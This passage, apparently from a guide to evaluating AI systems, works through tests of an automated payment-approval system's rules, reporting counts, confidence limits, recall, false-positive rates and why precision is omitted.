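| Over $10,000: two approvers | 230 | 226 |
| Over $50,000: three approvers | 0 | 0 |
| Tax office: one approver is enough | 12 | 0 |

The rule for payments over $50,000 was not tested, so evaluators should write some cases for it. The tax-office rule has a fault, perhaps because the code looks for "Tax office" while the case records contain the agency's official name. The system's own violation count would have been 0 for both rules, so it could not have distinguished them. The small gap for payments over $10,000 probably comes from misread amounts.

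Evaluators also need to count the violations of each rule. If all 230 payments over $10,000 had two approvers, the test shows that the rule lets compliant payments through, but not that it stops payments with fewer than two approvers.

### A report for the payment system

Exact counts let readers calculate their own limits, but few developers publish them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about the safety of leading AI models and found only one measure of harmful behaviour with an exact numerator and denominator.

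Suppose the company tests the payment system, with its original single rule, on a random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests, and annotators find no violations. The evaluators then take 60 other real e-mails, each about a different payment over $10,000, and remove a valid approval from each. The system sends requests it fails to parse to a person, and these count as not denied in the table. The figures in brackets are one-sided 95% limits.

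| Measure | 1,000 ordinary requests | 60 added violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 0 (prevalence at most 0.003) | 60, by design |
| Requests that meet the rule's condition | 230 | 60 |
| Unparsed cases | 20/1,000 = 0.02 (at most 0.029) | 4/60 = 0.07 (at most 0.15) |
| Parser: amount and approvers both right | 955/1,000 = 0.955 (at least 0.94) | 50/60 = 0.83 (at least 0.73) |
| Policy check: recall on reference records | Not estimable, 0 violations | 60/60 = 1.00 (at least 0.95) |
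| Policy check: false-positive rate on reference records | 0/1,000 = 0 (at most 0.003) | Not estimable, 0 compliant requests |
| Whole system: recall | Not estimable, 0 violations | 51/60 = 0.85 (at least 0.75) |
| Whole system: false-positive rate | 14/1,000 = 0.014 (at most 0.022) | Not estimable, 0 compliant requests |

The policy check made no mistakes on reference records, so the company should work on the parser. Of the nine violations that the system did not deny, four were unparsed and went to a person. The system parsed the other five incorrectly and allowed the payments. The parser also did worse on the added violations than on ordinary requests, possibly because unusual approvals are harder to parse.

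The table omits precision because neither set of cases has a realistic proportion of violations. If prevalence were 0.3%, the highest plausible value given the ordinary sample, a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.014 would give a precision of about 0.15. Precision would be lower if violations were rarer.
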